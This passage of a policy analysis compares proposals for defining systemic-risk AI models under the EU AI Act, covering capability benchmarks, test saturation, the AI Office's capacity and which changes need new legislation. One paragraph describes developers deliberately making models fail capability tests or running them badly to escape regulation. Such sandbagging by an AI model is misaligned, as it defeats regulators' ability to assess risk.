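**Legal certainty.** A provider can estimate training compute before it starts training, and it knows its spending from its accounts. Under the capability-test proposal, a laboratory that began training in January would not know which reference model would apply when it finished in September. Under the separated definition, a provider would be unsure which harms it had to examine. Value-chain duties would leave it unclear how much information is enough, which Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to settle with guidance.

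The tests would cost small firms little. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Six benchmarks at those limits would cost $6,000 and take 18 days of work, and testing of weak models would stop after the first. A small firm's main expense would be meeting the duties of Article 55, which would apply if its model scored well.

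Company rules are designed to exempt small firms, whereas value-chain duties apply to all of them. Meyers and colleagues themselves criticise an existing value-chain duty, which requires makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with many of their suppliers. A small firm may be unable to get every supplier to sign.

A developer could game the tests by training its model to fail them or by deliberately running them badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, prescribe how to run each test, and let the regulator's result override the developer's if it was substantially higher. They also expect developers to avoid low scores because they put off customers. That deters a company that advertises its benchmark results, but not one that sells to a few clients who test the model themselves.

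Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to test for them. This concern applies less to general benchmarks, which developers already run for marketing, than to tests of whether a model helps with weapons.

Even a test conducted honestly can give a misleading result. In the trial, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. The ranking was otherwise fairly stable, and removing any one of the four benchmarks reordered 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. Small changes still matter near the cut-off. A version of Mistral Large would have matched GPT-4o's score with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

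A test is saturated when the best models all get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark when the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In their trial, o3-mini already scored 97 percent on HumanEval. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A basket of tests therefore needs frequent replacement, and each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

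Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has units that always mean the same thing, as degrees on a thermometer do. A legal cut-off can partly avoid this objection because it only needs to rank models correctly. But a combined score also has to treat a gain on one test as equal to some gain on another, and the statistics do not show that those gains matter equally for risk.

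The proposals would place different demands on the AI Office, which has a few dozen people for AI safety. Company rules would suit it best because it would have few firms to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten in the United States that build frontier systems. Capability tests would need a standing expert group to choose benchmarks and check results. The separated definition would require specialists in discrimination and public information as well as security. Value-chain duties could produce far more reports than the Office could read, so their success would depend heavily on how well the shared database sorted them.

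### Which changes need a new law

The Commission could make some of these changes without reopening the Act.

| Change | Legal route |
|---|---|
| Move the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks | Delegated act under Article 51 |
| Specify how user numbers count in designation | Delegated act on Annex XIII |
| Clarify that harm to fundamental rights can affect the Union market | Guidelines |
| Explain what information firms should share | Guidelines |
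| Build an incident database | None needed if the industry does it voluntarily |
| Require every general-purpose provider to run capability tests | Probably new legislation |
| Drop the "most advanced" and market conditions | New legislation |
| Cover biological models that are not general-purpose | New legislation |
| Base duties on the size of the company | New legislation |
| Oblige every firm in the chain to share information | New legislation |

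Capability tests are the borderline case. Article 51 allows the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities, and providers must notify the Commission of any model that has those capabilities. A published benchmark threshold would therefore give providers a reason to test their models, but it would not clearly oblige them to test models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A provider that had never run the test could say it did not know whether its model met the threshold.

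The EU can change its threshold by delegated act, which is an advantage over California's law. A California state department recommends updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Center for Data Innovation, which also contrasts the two laws, wants the US Congress to require a definition based on capabilities, partly because the EU already has one in Article 3(64).

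Hacker and colleagues suggest that guidelines or a new recital could broaden the meaning of "Union market" before legislators remove the condition. Guidelines would be quicker, since a new recital would need an amending law, but they would not bind the Court of Justice. They also could not remove the words "most advanced" from Article 3(64), so the narrow reading of systemic risk would remain.

New legislation need not be much slower than a delegated act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force a little over eight months later. The objection period for a delegated act can alone last six months. But legislators hurried the Omnibus because the high-risk rules were about to apply, and a reform of the systemic-risk rules would have no such deadline to speed it up. Reopening the Act would also give governments that want a higher threshold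 a chance to add one.
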